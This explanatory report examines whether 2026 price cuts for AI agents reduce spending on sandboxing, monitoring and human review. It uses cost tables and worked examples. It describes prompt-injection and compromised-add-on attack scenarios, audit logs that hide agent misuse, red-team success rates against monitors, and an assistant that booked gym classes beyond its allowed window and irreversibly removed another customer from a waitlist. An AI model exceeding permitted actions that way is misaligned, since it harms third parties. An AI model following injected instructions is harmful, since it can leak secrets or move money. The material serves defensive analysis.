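# Does price competition in agent products erode investment in deployment safeguards?

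## Agents, their safeguards and who pays for them

An AI agent is software that uses tools such as files, web browsers and business software to complete multi-step tasks with limited human involvement. Companies sell agents that write code, answer customer complaints, approve purchases and book appointments. Because an agent acts on real systems, its mistakes can delete data, leak secrets or move money, so the companies that sell and use agents add deployment safeguards, which are protections that operate while the agent is in use. Sandboxing runs the agent in an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts it can reach. Monitoring automatically records and checks the agent's actions, during the task or afterwards. In human review, a person approves actions beforehand or checks them later. These safeguards cost money, and during 2026 agent vendors cut their prices in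 response to one another. Whether those price cuts reduce spending on safeguards depends on what each safeguard does and who pays for it.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that "agent" has no consensus definition, though most definitions include some independent planning and action over several steps. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) set a practical threshold that included at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, and write access to a computer. By this standard, a system that looks up an order, checks the refund policy and sends the money back is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts an email about the refund is not.

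### From a bug report to a fix

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, describes one such product, Copilot cloud agent, in its *Application card*. Suppose an online shop charges sales tax twice on some orders. A developer at the shop writes up the fault as an issue, an entry in the project's list of things to fix, and assigns it to the agent. GitHub starts a temporary computing environment for the session. The agent's software sends the issue and the relevant code to a large language model, which returns a next step, such as opening a file, changing a line or running the tests. The agent carries out the step, sends the result back to the model and repeats the process until it has a candidate fix. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change that people can inspect before merging it into the shop's main code.

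The temporary environment is the sandbox. A firewall blocks connections to unauthorised addresses. The agent can reach only the repository it is working on, can push changes only to a single branch and never directly to the main one, and receives only the passwords and keys the customer has set aside for it. These limits matter because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent will read and the model treats that text as an instruction. The firewall still blocks unauthorised connections when the model follows such an instruction. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a help page for the rival coding agent Codex, lists stolen code, stolen secrets and malware among the risks of letting an agent online.

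Weak isolation can let an attack on one agent spread to others. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies describe a hypothetical customer support agent with a poorly vetted scheduling add-on. An attacker who takes over the add-on can use the agent's standing permissions, then move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

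Monitoring checks the actions that the sandbox permits. The shop's agent is allowed to edit the code that calculates tax, and a firewall would not stop it from introducing a security hole there. While the agent is still working, GitHub's scanners check the new code for known kinds of vulnerability, exposed passwords and unsafe third-party components. Each change also links to the full session log, so a developer who finds a wrong tax rate a month later can trace how it got there. But logs can fail to reveal an attack. In another of the six agencies' scenarios, an attacker uses a trusted purchasing agent to alter contracts and approve payments, and the audit trail looks normal because the actions run under the agent's own identity.

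Human review comes last in this example, when the developer reads the pull request and decides whether to merge it. A fix that removes sales tax altogether might pass the security scans, but a person who knows the shop owes that tax would catch it. GitHub warns that generated code can look valid and still be wrong, and it makes customers responsible for checking. It doesn't control how much time the developer spends reviewing the change.

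Other products involve the person earlier in the process. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex combines a sandbox with an approval policy. The agent works freely inside its workspace but by default must ask before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. One safeguard can replace another. Anthropic says it built a sandbox into its coding agent, Claude Code, partly because people who must repeatedly click "approve" pay less attention to what they are approving, and a boundary set in advance removes many of the prompts. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale and recommends requiring approval at significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions. A vendor that cuts approval prompts may therefore have weakened protection, left it unchanged or even improved it.

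### The supply chain and the bill

A single agent task can involve up to three businesses. The model provider trains and serves the underlying AI model, the agent vendor sells the agent product, and the deployer uses the agent in its business, as the online shop does. OpenAI is both model provider and vendor for Codex. Three companies share the roles for Breeze, an agent builder from the business software company HubSpot. OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot supplies the platform, and a client company configures the agent and decides which of its actions need approval.

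Each business can apply some safeguards better than the others can. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that model providers have more technical expertise, while vendors and deployers know more about where and how the agent will run. It is best for the model provider to teach a model, once, not to reproduce sensitive training data, and for the deployer to decide which passwords an agent may hold. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that no one in the chain has complete information about the system, and that users may not know about weaknesses found by others earlier in the chain.

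The per-task price is what the buyer pays for one completed task, in whatever unit the vendor charges. GitHub charges for tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, at rates that vary by model, and converts the total into credits worth one cent each. Some safeguards are included in the price and others cost extra. GitHub includes sandboxing on the developer's own machine in the standard Copilot subscription but charges separately for cloud sandboxes. Ten minutes with 4 GiB of memory costs $0.0216, which GitHub deducts first from the plan's included usage. Since June 1, 2026, automated Copilot reviews of code in private repositories have used computing minutes as well as credits, a change GitHub (2026) announced in April. Codex buyers can send approval requests to a second AI agent instead of a person, but OpenAI notes that the extra model calls can add to their usage. Codex can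 also export detailed logs, but the deployer must switch this on and choose where to send them.

The deployer also pays its own staff to do the human review, and this expense doesn't appear on any vendor's invoice. Vendors and model providers pay to design the sandbox, test the agent against attacks and keep the defaults safe.

A vendor under price pressure cannot cut a review that its customer's employees perform, but it can take a safeguard out of the basic price and charge for it separately. The advertised price then falls, though the full cost of a well-protected task may not, and buyers can save money by leaving the safeguard off. Gardhouse and colleagues cite American experience of software providers shifting risk management onto users, and they warn that this works badly where the people responsible lack practical control. Separate charges can also help, because a vendor that earns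 money from sandboxes has a reason to keep improving them.

### Outsiders and hidden quality

Some of the damage agents do is external harm, meaning that it falls on someone who is neither the buyer nor the seller. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a case, reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted time frame. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. That customer lost a place, while the user got the classes and the vendor still had a working product. The agency recommends human review where an agent's actions may affect other people, but neither the buyer nor the seller gains much by paying for it. Agents that browse the web raise this problem constantly because, as Staufer and colleagues observe, they operate on sites whose owners may have no relationship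 with the developer. But deployers have every reason to pay for prevention when the harm is to themselves, as when an agent wipes their own files.

Unobserved quality is a feature that buyers value but cannot check before buying, and sometimes not afterwards. A buyer knows an agent's price, but it is much harder to learn what share of harmful actions the vendor's monitoring catches, because serious failures are rare and a year without one may be due to good monitoring or good luck. Staufer and colleagues note that a business using a platform such as HubSpot's cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Some safeguards are easier to check. A Codex user can run commands inside the sandbox to see what it blocks, and a deployer can watch its own reviewers at work. Monitoring on the vendor's servers is the hardest of the three to judge from outside. If buyers cannot tell strong protection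 from weak, a vendor that spends more on protection will struggle to charge more.

### How price cuts could reach the safeguards

The claim that competition erodes safeguards depends on four steps, any of which can fail: rivals cut prices, margins shrink, vendors cut their safeguard budgets, and protection falls.

Suppose a vendor charges $1.00 per task and spends 10 cents on safeguards and 70 cents on running the model and everything else. Its margin, the price per task minus the cost of serving that task (safeguards included), is 20 cents. A rival then drops its price to 85 cents and the vendor follows. If the cost of running the model has meanwhile fallen by 15 cents, the margin is still 20 cents and there is no pressure to cut safeguards. This is a cost-driven price fall. If costs haven't changed, the margin drops to 5 cents, which is a margin-driven price fall. The chain from price competition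 to lower safeguard investment gets past its first step only in this second case. Buyers can't tell the two cases apart by price, since they see 85 cents in both.

A vendor with a thin margin still has to choose what to cut. Halving the safeguards would save it 5 cents a task. Suppose the cut leads to one extra incident in every 10,000 tasks, and each incident costs the vendor $1,000 in compensation and lost customers. The expected loss is then 10 cents a task, twice the saving, and a vendor that understands its risks will keep the safeguards. If outsiders instead bear $900 of each $1,000, the vendor's expected loss falls to one cent and the cut becomes profitable. The vendor's expected loss also falls when failures stay hidden, since customers do not leave over failures they never learn about. Laws or contracts that set a minimum level of protection can prevent the cut even when it would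 be profitable, and a vendor with patient investors may accept the lower margin for a while.

A vendor can spend less on safeguards without weakening protection. It may be paying less for the same computing time, or replacing approval prompts that people had stopped reading with a sandbox that works better.

Protection can also fall while the vendor's margin and safeguard budget remain healthy. Low prices encourage deployers to give agents more work, and a team that used to read ten pull requests a day may skim fifty.

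### Three meanings of erosion

People who say that competition erodes safeguards could mean that vendors spend less on them in total, that they spend less per task, or that each task runs with less protection. An invented example shows how far these can diverge. In the first year, a vendor handles one million tasks and spends 10 cents monitoring each. In the second year, it handles five million and spends 4 cents on each. One task in a thousand is harmful, and a check catches 90 percent of the harmful tasks it covers. The table compares two ways that spending per task could fall to 4 cents. Either the price of a check falls from 10 cents to 4, or the price stays at 10 cents and the vendor checks only 40 percent of tasks.

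| | Year 1 | Year 2, cheaper checks | Year 2, fewer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Spending per task | $0.10 | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| Total spending | $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Share of tasks checked | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Harmful tasks that get through | 100 | 500 | 3,200 |
| Harmful tasks that get through, per million | 100 | 100 | 640 |

Total spending on safeguards doubles while spending per task falls by 60 percent, so a vendor could truthfully announce record investment in safety even though each task gets less than half of what it used to. Neither figure shows whether users are worse protected. On the same budget, a task is exactly as safe as before if the checks have become cheaper, but more than six times as many harmful tasks per million get through if the vendor runs fewer checks.

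Of these meanings, protection per task therefore matters most to the question of erosion, and it is the hardest to measure from outside. Even when it holds steady, the number of failures grows with use, from 100 to 500 in the example. That increase comes from the extra tasks rather than weaker protection, but the distinction may not matter to the people affected by the additional 400 failures.

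## How far agent prices have fallen, and why

Agent vendors either pay a provider for a model by the token or pay to run their own, so the price cuts of 2026 show most clearly in token prices. Providers list one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher one for output tokens, which it writes. They list a third, much lower price for cached input, which is text the model has already processed and the provider has stored for reuse.

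### The 2026 price cuts

Prices rose before they fell. In April OpenAI priced GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the price of GPT-5.4. OpenAI argued that shorter responses would offset part of the increase. Usage logs from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, showed that actual costs still rose by 49 to 92 percent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor*.

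The cuts began in China, where the model provider DeepSeek lowered the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 percent in late May, as Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) reported. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) traces the American cuts that followed between July and September. The table lists the main ones and the changes since then, in dollars per million tokens.

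| Date (2026) | Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 → 0.20 | 6.00 → 1.20 | 0.10 → 0.02 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.50 → 2.00 | 15 → 12 | 0.25 → 0.20 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol (promotion) | 5 → 4 | 30 → 20 | 0.50 → 0.40 |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5 → 5.1 | 10 | 50 | 1.00 → 0.25 |
| September 22 | GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Sol | 4 → 2 | 20 → 10 | 0.40 → 0.20 |
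| September 22 | GPT-5.6 Luna → GPT-6 Luna | 0.20 → 0.10 | 1.20 → 0.50 | 0.02 → 0.01 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5 → 5.5 | 5 → 4 | 25 → 20 | 0.50 → 0.20 |
| September 29 | GPT-6 Sol → GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 10 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 → 5.2 | 10 → 8 | 50 → 40 | 0.25 → 0.20 |
| November 17 | GPT-6 Astra → GPT-6.2 Astra | 10 → 8 | 50 → 40 | 1.00 → 0.40 |
| December 1 | Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | 2 → 4 | 10 → 20 | 0.10 → 0.20 |

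The input price of Sol, OpenAI's model for everyday work, fell by 60 percent between August and the end of September, and its cached price fell by 80 percent. The input price of Luna, the smallest model, fell by 90 percent in under two months. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 in June at a temporary discount and made the discount permanent in August.

The last row shows a price increase. Google doubled the price of its two flagship models on December 1, and *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it had announced the increase from the start. Some Chinese prices have risen too. Since August 17, DeepSeek has charged double for V4 during Beijing's working hours, so a million output tokens cost 12 yuan instead of 6. Analysts at Bank of America see Chinese providers moving from flat cuts in token prices to tiered pricing, with the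 cost of a whole task as the main measure. *Зафиксирован слом модели ценообразования на рынке КНР* (Darth Sahara, 2026) presents their analysis as the end of the token price war and a shift to paying for finished tasks. But the price change it describes, DeepSeek's peak rate, is still a price per token, and average token prices still fell from $2.04 per million in late May to about $1.17 in August, according to an index it cites.

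### From token prices to the price of a task

Token prices are a poor guide to what an agent costs because an agent reads the same text many times. At every step, its software sends the model the whole history of the task, including instructions, files and earlier results, and most of that text comes from the cache. The cached price can therefore determine the bill, though it hardly matters to someone asking a chatbot a single question.

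In *Two Meters*, a developer who blogs as paddo (2026) priced ten days of work in Claude Code at Anthropic's list rates. On Fable 5, reading cached text made up 67 percent of the cost, storing new text in the cache about 20 percent, and output 12 percent. With Fable 5.1, the price of reading cached text fell by 75 percent and no other price changed. Steps that would have cost 45 cents each at the old price now cost 26 cents, about 43 percent less.

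Woolf puts cached reading at 96 to 99 percent of token expenditure and infers that the same price cut lowered total costs by 70 to 75 percent. The two accounts are consistent if Woolf's figure is a share of tokens rather than of money. At Fable 5's prices, paddo's bill implies that about 97 percent of the tokens were cached reads, but they were cheap enough to make up only two thirds of the cost. The 43 percent saving is therefore the better guide to the fall in total costs, and it agrees with Anthropic's own estimate of up to about 45 percent.

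The online shop's tax bug shows how to calculate the price of a task. Suppose the agent needs 30 steps and reads an average of 50,000 cached tokens at each, or 1.5 million in total. It also stores 80,000 tokens of new text in the cache and writes 20,000 tokens of output. These token counts are invented, but the prices are Anthropic's. *Claude Opus 5.5* (Vonk, 2026) lists the price of storing text in the cache as $6.25 per million tokens for Opus 5 and $5 for Opus 5.5.

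| | Tokens | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading cached text | 1,500,000 | $0.75 | $0.30 |
| Storing new text | 80,000 | $0.50 | $0.40 |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.50 | $0.40 |
| One attempt | | $1.75 | $1.10 |

Anthropic cut the input and output prices by 20 percent, yet the attempt costs 37 percent less.

The shop also pays for attempts that fail. If the agent fixes the bug 80 percent of the time and the developer reruns it after each failure, a working fix takes 1.25 attempts on average and costs $2.19 with Opus 5 or $1.38 with Opus 5.5. If the newer model succeeded only half the time, a fix would take two attempts on average and cost $2.20, which would eliminate the saving. The developer's time spent finding the failures would add to the cost.

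Models also differ in how many tokens they use, and users can change the number by adjusting a model's effort setting. In a test of whether agents' code was good enough to merge into real projects, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "high" setting. Opus 5.5, at half the token price, cost $12.82 at "max" for nearly the same score. Setting Fable 5.2 to "max" raised its cost to $44.70 and gave a worse score than the setting just below, according to Anthropic's own documentation, as reported in Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40 percent more per task than Opus 4.6, even at identical token rates.

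OpenAI estimates in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) that Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier at roughly 6 percent of the cost per task. A task that cost a dollar in mid-2025 would cost about 6 cents in mid-2026. The estimate compares a small new model with large old ones, and the drop reflects both technical progress and a price cut. OpenAI cut all of Luna's token prices by 80 percent in July, on the day it published the estimate, so the same task would have cost about 30 cents the day before. Technical progress and Luna's launch price account for the fall from a dollar to 30 cents, and the July cut accounts for the remaining 24 cents.

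### Subscriptions, resolutions and actions

Many buyers pay for a monthly subscription and never see a token price. In July a Claude Pro subscription cost $20 a month and the larger Max plan $100, according to *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*. In June Google cut the monthly price of its cheapest paid AI plan by three dollars, to $4.99, and Meta introduced its first paid tiers, starting at $7.99, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026).

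A subscription's price per task depends on how much work the plan allows. In July, OpenAI kept its subscription prices and quotas the same but made Luna and Terra use less of the quota, so each task became cheaper for subscribers too. Anthropic's September cut in cached prices applied only to usage billed by the token. Fable 5.1 also tended to write more than its predecessor, and some Max subscribers complained that they were using up a five-hour allowance in 15 to 20 minutes. For them, paddo argues, the new model used more of the allowance without being cheaper. The same release could therefore lower the price per task for a customer paying by the token and raise it for a subscriber.

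Vendors of business agents may instead charge per resolution, meaning a customer request that the agent settles, or per action, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The billing unit determines who pays for wasted work. Suppose a vendor charges $1 for each complaint its agent resolves, and each attempt uses 40 cents' worth of tokens. If the agent resolves four complaints in five, the vendor spends 50 cents on tokens for every dollar it earns. If it resolves only two in five, the vendor spends the whole dollar. Under token billing, the business using the agent would pay for those failures. Under per-action billing, that business pays more when the agent takes unnecessary actions.

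Charging per resolution also separates the customer's price from the price of the model. If token prices halve, the vendor in this example keeps an extra 25 cents per resolved complaint until a rival offers the same service for less. Token price cuts can therefore reduce a model provider's margin while increasing the margins of the agent vendors that buy from it.

### How much came from costs and how much from margins

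A fall in price is the sum of a fall in cost and a fall in margin. Luna is the best case for estimating each, because OpenAI has published figures on its savings. The company used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the low-level software that runs the model on its chips, and reports that this helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20 percent.

Luna usage that sold for $1.00 before the cut now sells for 20 cents. If that usage used to cost OpenAI 60 cents to serve, a 20 percent saving in serving costs would account for 12 cents of the cut. The other 68 cents would come out of OpenAI's margin, turning a 40-cent profit into a 28-cent loss. Even if the usage had cost the full dollar to serve, the saving would account for only 20 cents of the 80-cent cut. For OpenAI to at least break even at the new price, the old cost must have been at most 25 cents, so the old margin must have been at least 75 cents.

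OpenAI also reports a gain of more than 15 percent in the efficiency of generating tokens. Even if that gain is entirely separate, the combined saving is about 30 percent, and at least 50 of the 80 cents still come from the margin. On the published figures, most of the cut therefore came from the margin, so either Luna had been very profitable at its launch price or OpenAI started selling it at a loss. The main doubt is whether OpenAI made other savings it did not quantify, since it also credits years of improvements in how it builds and serves its models.

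The other cuts of July 30 fit this reading. Terra's price fell by 20 percent, in line with the reported saving, while Sol's stayed the same. OpenAI made its deepest cut to Luna, which faced the cheapest rivals. DeepSeek's V4 Flash had been on sale since April at 14 cents per million input tokens, compared with a dollar for Luna. According to Woolf, OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task shows that Luna would have lost to another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, without the cut. The cut also came unusually soon, three weeks after launch. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* notes that such cuts often come months after a launch.

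The evidence that lower costs drove the price cut is stronger for Opus 5.5. Anthropic stated that the model needs less computing power to serve than Opus 5 and that the price reflects this. The company didn't say how much it saves, so readers can't tell whether its margin grew, shrank or stayed the same. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model costs 40 percent less to run than Opus 5, but that figure refers to the customer's cost.

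Rivals' prices also moved together too closely for costs alone to explain. A week after Opus 5.5 launched with a cached price of 5 percent of its input price, OpenAI halved Sol's cached price to reach the same ratio. In November Anthropic cut Fable from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40, and eight days later OpenAI made the same change to Astra. Two companies with different models and computing contracts are unlikely to have the same costs to the dollar, so each is probably watching what the other charges. But matching prices don't prove thin margins, because both companies may have had savings to pass on.

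Temporary prices are more revealing. Google must have chosen to earn less, or lose more, while developers tried its new models at the introductory rate, because its costs did not double overnight when the price did on December 1. OpenAI's August price cut to Sol was also a promotion. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on the company's developer forum, lists the cut as guaranteed only until November 21.

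Open-weight models keep pressure on prices. Their developers publish the trained model, so any company with suitable computers can run it and compete to sell access. Huxiu's *DeepSeek涨价背后* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 29 percent of tokens in June but accounted for less than 4 percent of spending on the gateway that the cloud company Vercel runs between applications and models. This implies that the average token from a closed model cost about ten times as much as one from an open-weight model. The article also describes a developer in Dallas who spends $500 a month on Claude and ChatGPT for planning and checking, and $200 on Chinese models that do about 90 percent of the tasks.

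Buyers can easily move work between models, often by changing one setting. On the day of the Luna price cut, the programmer Willison (2026) switched a demonstration site from a Google model to Luna because Luna had become slightly cheaper. A provider that keeps its price high can lose this kind of work within hours.

Even so, analysts quoted in *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) attribute low Chinese prices to falling service costs as well as discounts meant to win market share. An unnamed industry insider told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that DeepSeek's price was approaching the cost of the electricity needed to generate the tokens. If so, little was left to pay for chips, staff or safeguards.

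Older software companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Figma and Workday, have also offered new discounts on their AI products, according to The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI*. Because the discounts are aimed at keeping customers, they seem to come out of the companies' margins, but the companies may also be paying less for the models inside their products. If a vendor's model bill fell by 40 percent, for example, it could offer a generous discount without giving up any margin.

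### Why bills rose anyway

By October, the average token passing through Vercel's gateway cost 43.3 percent of its April price. Total spending still rose, so customers must have bought more than 2.3 times as many tokens. The fall in the average price overstates the cuts in list prices if customers also moved work to cheaper models or read more text from the cache.

Part of the growth came from agents taking on longer jobs. Axios notes that newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use far more tokens on such tasks. Extra effort also adds to the bill. When the testing company Artificial Analysis ran both models at maximum effort, Fable 5.1 produced 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5, and the cost per task rose from $3.14 to $3.69 despite the cheaper cache. Woolf's more cheerful explanation is that models have improved faster than their prices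 have fallen, so people find more uses for them.

Higher bills increase price competition. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) describes American companies competing with cheaper Chinese rivals for customers who are increasingly wary of the cost of AI. A finance director whose monthly bill rises will ask for a lower price or switch off optional safeguards, even if each task costs half what it did.

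### Losses and investors' money

There is little public information about margins. OpenAI's July announcement gives its savings as percentages, without the cost per token or per task. Huxiu reports that MiniMax, a Chinese provider, was still making large losses in August. But a company-wide loss includes the cost of training new models, so a provider can lose money overall while making a profit on each task.

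Independent agent vendors buy models from companies that sell competing agents. OpenAI can take a smaller profit on its model, its Codex agent or both. A vendor that builds its agent on OpenAI's model has to match the price of Codex and still cover its other costs with what remains after paying OpenAI.

Investors can fund a company's safeguards when its margins are too thin to cover them. They pay for growth they expect to be profitable later, and a serious accident could prevent those profits. Investor funding works best for fixed costs. Designing a sandbox or testing an agent against attacks costs about the same whether the vendor handles one million tasks or twenty million, so one round of funding can cover it. But monitoring uses computing time on every task, so its cost grows with sales.

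Suppose a vendor charges 75 cents for a task that costs 80 cents to serve, including 10 cents for safeguards. Its investors cover an annual loss of $50,000 at one million tasks a year, or $1 million at twenty million. Halving spending on safeguards would let the vendor break even. Its managers have little reason to make that cut while investors reward growth, but it will be one of the quickest savings available when investors start asking for profits.

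The best-funded companies have so far paired lower prices with claims of stronger protection. Anthropic says the cheaper Opus 5.5 has the safeguards developed for its most capable models and resists prompt injection better than Opus 5. OpenAI lowered Astra's price in November while tightening its restrictions on cybersecurity work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). Both examples are evidence against the idea that price cuts lead directly to weaker safeguards. However, they mostly concern the model's behavior and refusals, and neither company gave a figure for its spending on them.

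This protection lasts only as long as the funding does. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode* warns that a price war could slow revenue growth at companies that have committed to enormous infrastructure investments. If investors lost patience as a result, vendors would have to reduce their loss on each task just when low prices had brought them more tasks than ever.

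## What sandboxing, monitoring and human review cost per task

OpenAI estimates that a task that cost one dollar in mid-2025 cost six cents a year later. If a safeguard costs two cents per task throughout, it goes from 2% of the task's price to a third of it. Some safeguards get cheaper along with the agent because they run on the same kind of AI models. Others depend on wages or the rent of ordinary computers, which don't fall with token prices.

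### Renting a sandbox

Companies that host agents can isolate them in containers or microVMs. Containers keep each program's files and processes separate but share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. *Tide* (2026) explains that agent platforms have come to prefer microVMs because one physical machine serves many customers and a shared kernel is too weak a boundary between them. The extra isolation costs money. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), DeepSeek's account of its own sandbox system, notes that microVMs need more memory than containers and start more slowly.

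AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* gives the example of a customer support agent that runs for ten minutes in a microVM but spends 90 percent of that time waiting for the model, other software or a person. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges 0.21 cents for the minute of processor time the agent uses and 0.46 cents for memory, or 0.67 cents in total. In another example, an agent that books travel through a web browser costs 1.23 cents for ten minutes.

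Other companies bill differently. According to E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?*, the sandbox provider charges for reserved processors and memory, whether or not they are in use, at about 10.9 cents an hour for the default size. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists a fee of 8 cents an hour for running an agent on the company's servers, in addition to token charges. OpenAI charges 3 cents per 20-minute session for its smallest container. The table converts these rates, and the GitHub rate given earlier, into the cost of one ten-minute task. The sandboxes differ in size, so the table shows the range of prices and does not rank the providers.

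| Sandbox | Basis of the charge | Ten-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, support agent | Processor time and memory used | 0.67 cents |
| Anthropic, hosted agent | Time the session is running | 1.3 cents |
| E2B, default size | Processors and memory reserved | 1.8 cents |
| GitHub, 4 GiB | Time and memory | 2.2 cents |
| OpenAI, 1 GB | 20-minute session | 3 cents |

Superagent's *AI Code Sandbox Benchmark 2026* compares seven providers' prices for a sandbox of one fixed size. They range from about 8 to 23 cents an hour, or 1.4 to 3.8 cents for ten minutes.

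For short tasks, the billing unit can matter more than the hourly rate. OpenAI told customers it would bill containers in 20-minute increments from March 31, according to an email quoted in the forum thread *Responses API Container Duration Metrics*. The container for a two-minute task then costs the full 3 cents, half the price of a 6-cent task, unless several tasks share it.

Sandbox prices have not fallen the way token prices have. Pump's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a guide to the AWS service, gives earlier rates of $0.0895 per processor-hour and $0.00945 per gigabyte-hour of memory. AWS now charges $0.1276 and $0.0169 for a new version, increases of 43 and 79 percent. The new version stops charging for memory after it has been idle for two minutes, which offsets some of the increase. But at the old rates, the support agent would have cost no more than 0.54 cents, even if it had used its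 peak memory for the whole ten minutes.

Better engineering could still bring rents down, because sandboxes are nearly idle while the model works and need a burst of computing power only when the agent runs a tool. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) calculates that shutting the sandbox down after every tool call would cut the cost of the sandbox itself by 65 percent, but saving and restoring its contents each time would raise the total bill to 4.9 times the cost of leaving it on. The paper estimates that an ideal system could cut the total to a third.

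Hourly rates don't include the staff time needed to build and configure a sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation. This work grows with the number of tools rather than the number of tasks. If it takes one engineer who costs $200,000 a year, it adds 20 cents per task for a vendor that handles a million tasks a year and one cent for a vendor that handles twenty million. Small vendors can avoid most of this cost by renting a sandbox that another company maintains.

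### Models that check models

The cheapest monitoring uses no AI model. In another AWS example, a company pays $6.50 a month to log 200,000 agent runs, or about 0.003 cents each. Checking an action against a fixed rule costs 0.0025 cents. One AWS sample rule lets an agent issue refunds only below $200. It would block a $5,000 refund but allow any $150 refund, including a fraudulent one.

A model can make that kind of distinction, at a higher price. AWS charges $45.75 to have a model read and score 15,000 customer conversations, or 0.31 cents each. Most of that is for the 12,000 tokens of text in each conversation, so the cost falls when the monitoring model gets cheaper. Another example on the same AWS page uses token rates nine times as high. If those are old rates that AWS hasn't updated, the same check used to cost more than 2 cents per conversation.

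Anthropic has published the clearest record of falling monitoring costs. Its Constitutional Classifiers are models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, such as help with making weapons. Anthropic reports that the first version, from 2025, raised computing costs by 23.7 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that costs a fortieth as much to run as the paper's baseline, a large classifier that examines every exchange in full.

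The saving comes from checking in two stages. According to the United Nations University (UNU), a probe, a tiny classifier that reads signals inside the main model, screens every exchange at negligible cost. It flags about 5.5 percent of exchanges, and only these go to the large classifier. The security company NeuralTrust (2026) puts the total overhead at about 1 percent. Anthropic also found the new system harder to defeat, so protection improved even though spending on this safeguard fell.

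These classifiers detect dangerous information, but an agent can do damage without producing any. Claude Code's auto mode therefore uses a classifier to check shell commands, web requests and most other actions before they run, though the agent can read files and edit the project without a check. The classifier first gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is to block, it reviews the action again, this time with reasoning. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 percent, so roughly one action in twelve needed the expensive second stage.

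Codex needs fewer checks because its second agent reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the second agent reviewed the other 720 and refused 7. A well-configured sandbox therefore lowers the cost of monitoring, and OpenAI's product guide, *Auto-review*, advises customers who see too many routine reviews to adjust the sandbox first.

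Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the dollar cost of an automated check on an agent's action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned at launch of a small effect on token use, cost and speed. In the forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer found that the automated reviewer had taken far more turns than the models the team had chosen, and asked how to turn it off. Another user replied that the team could go back to approving actions by hand or loosen its policies.

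Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that most subscribers would no longer pay for the classifier's tokens. Those subscribers now save nothing by switching the classifier off, but Anthropic's cost grows with every action, and it could reduce that cost by checking less.

Other monitoring costs are fixed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its team spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system to find weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British safety company, tested auto mode for two weeks. Anthropic's fixes then cut the share of Apollo's attacks that the classifier missed from 12 to 7 percent.

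Training a model to resist attacks is also a fixed cost, and it can leave few successful attacks for a monitor to stop. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to make 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several agents. Without a monitor, an average of 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models, and none succeeded with auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19 percent succeeded in Codex's unrestricted mode and 5.8 percent with Auto-review, so Auto-review stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

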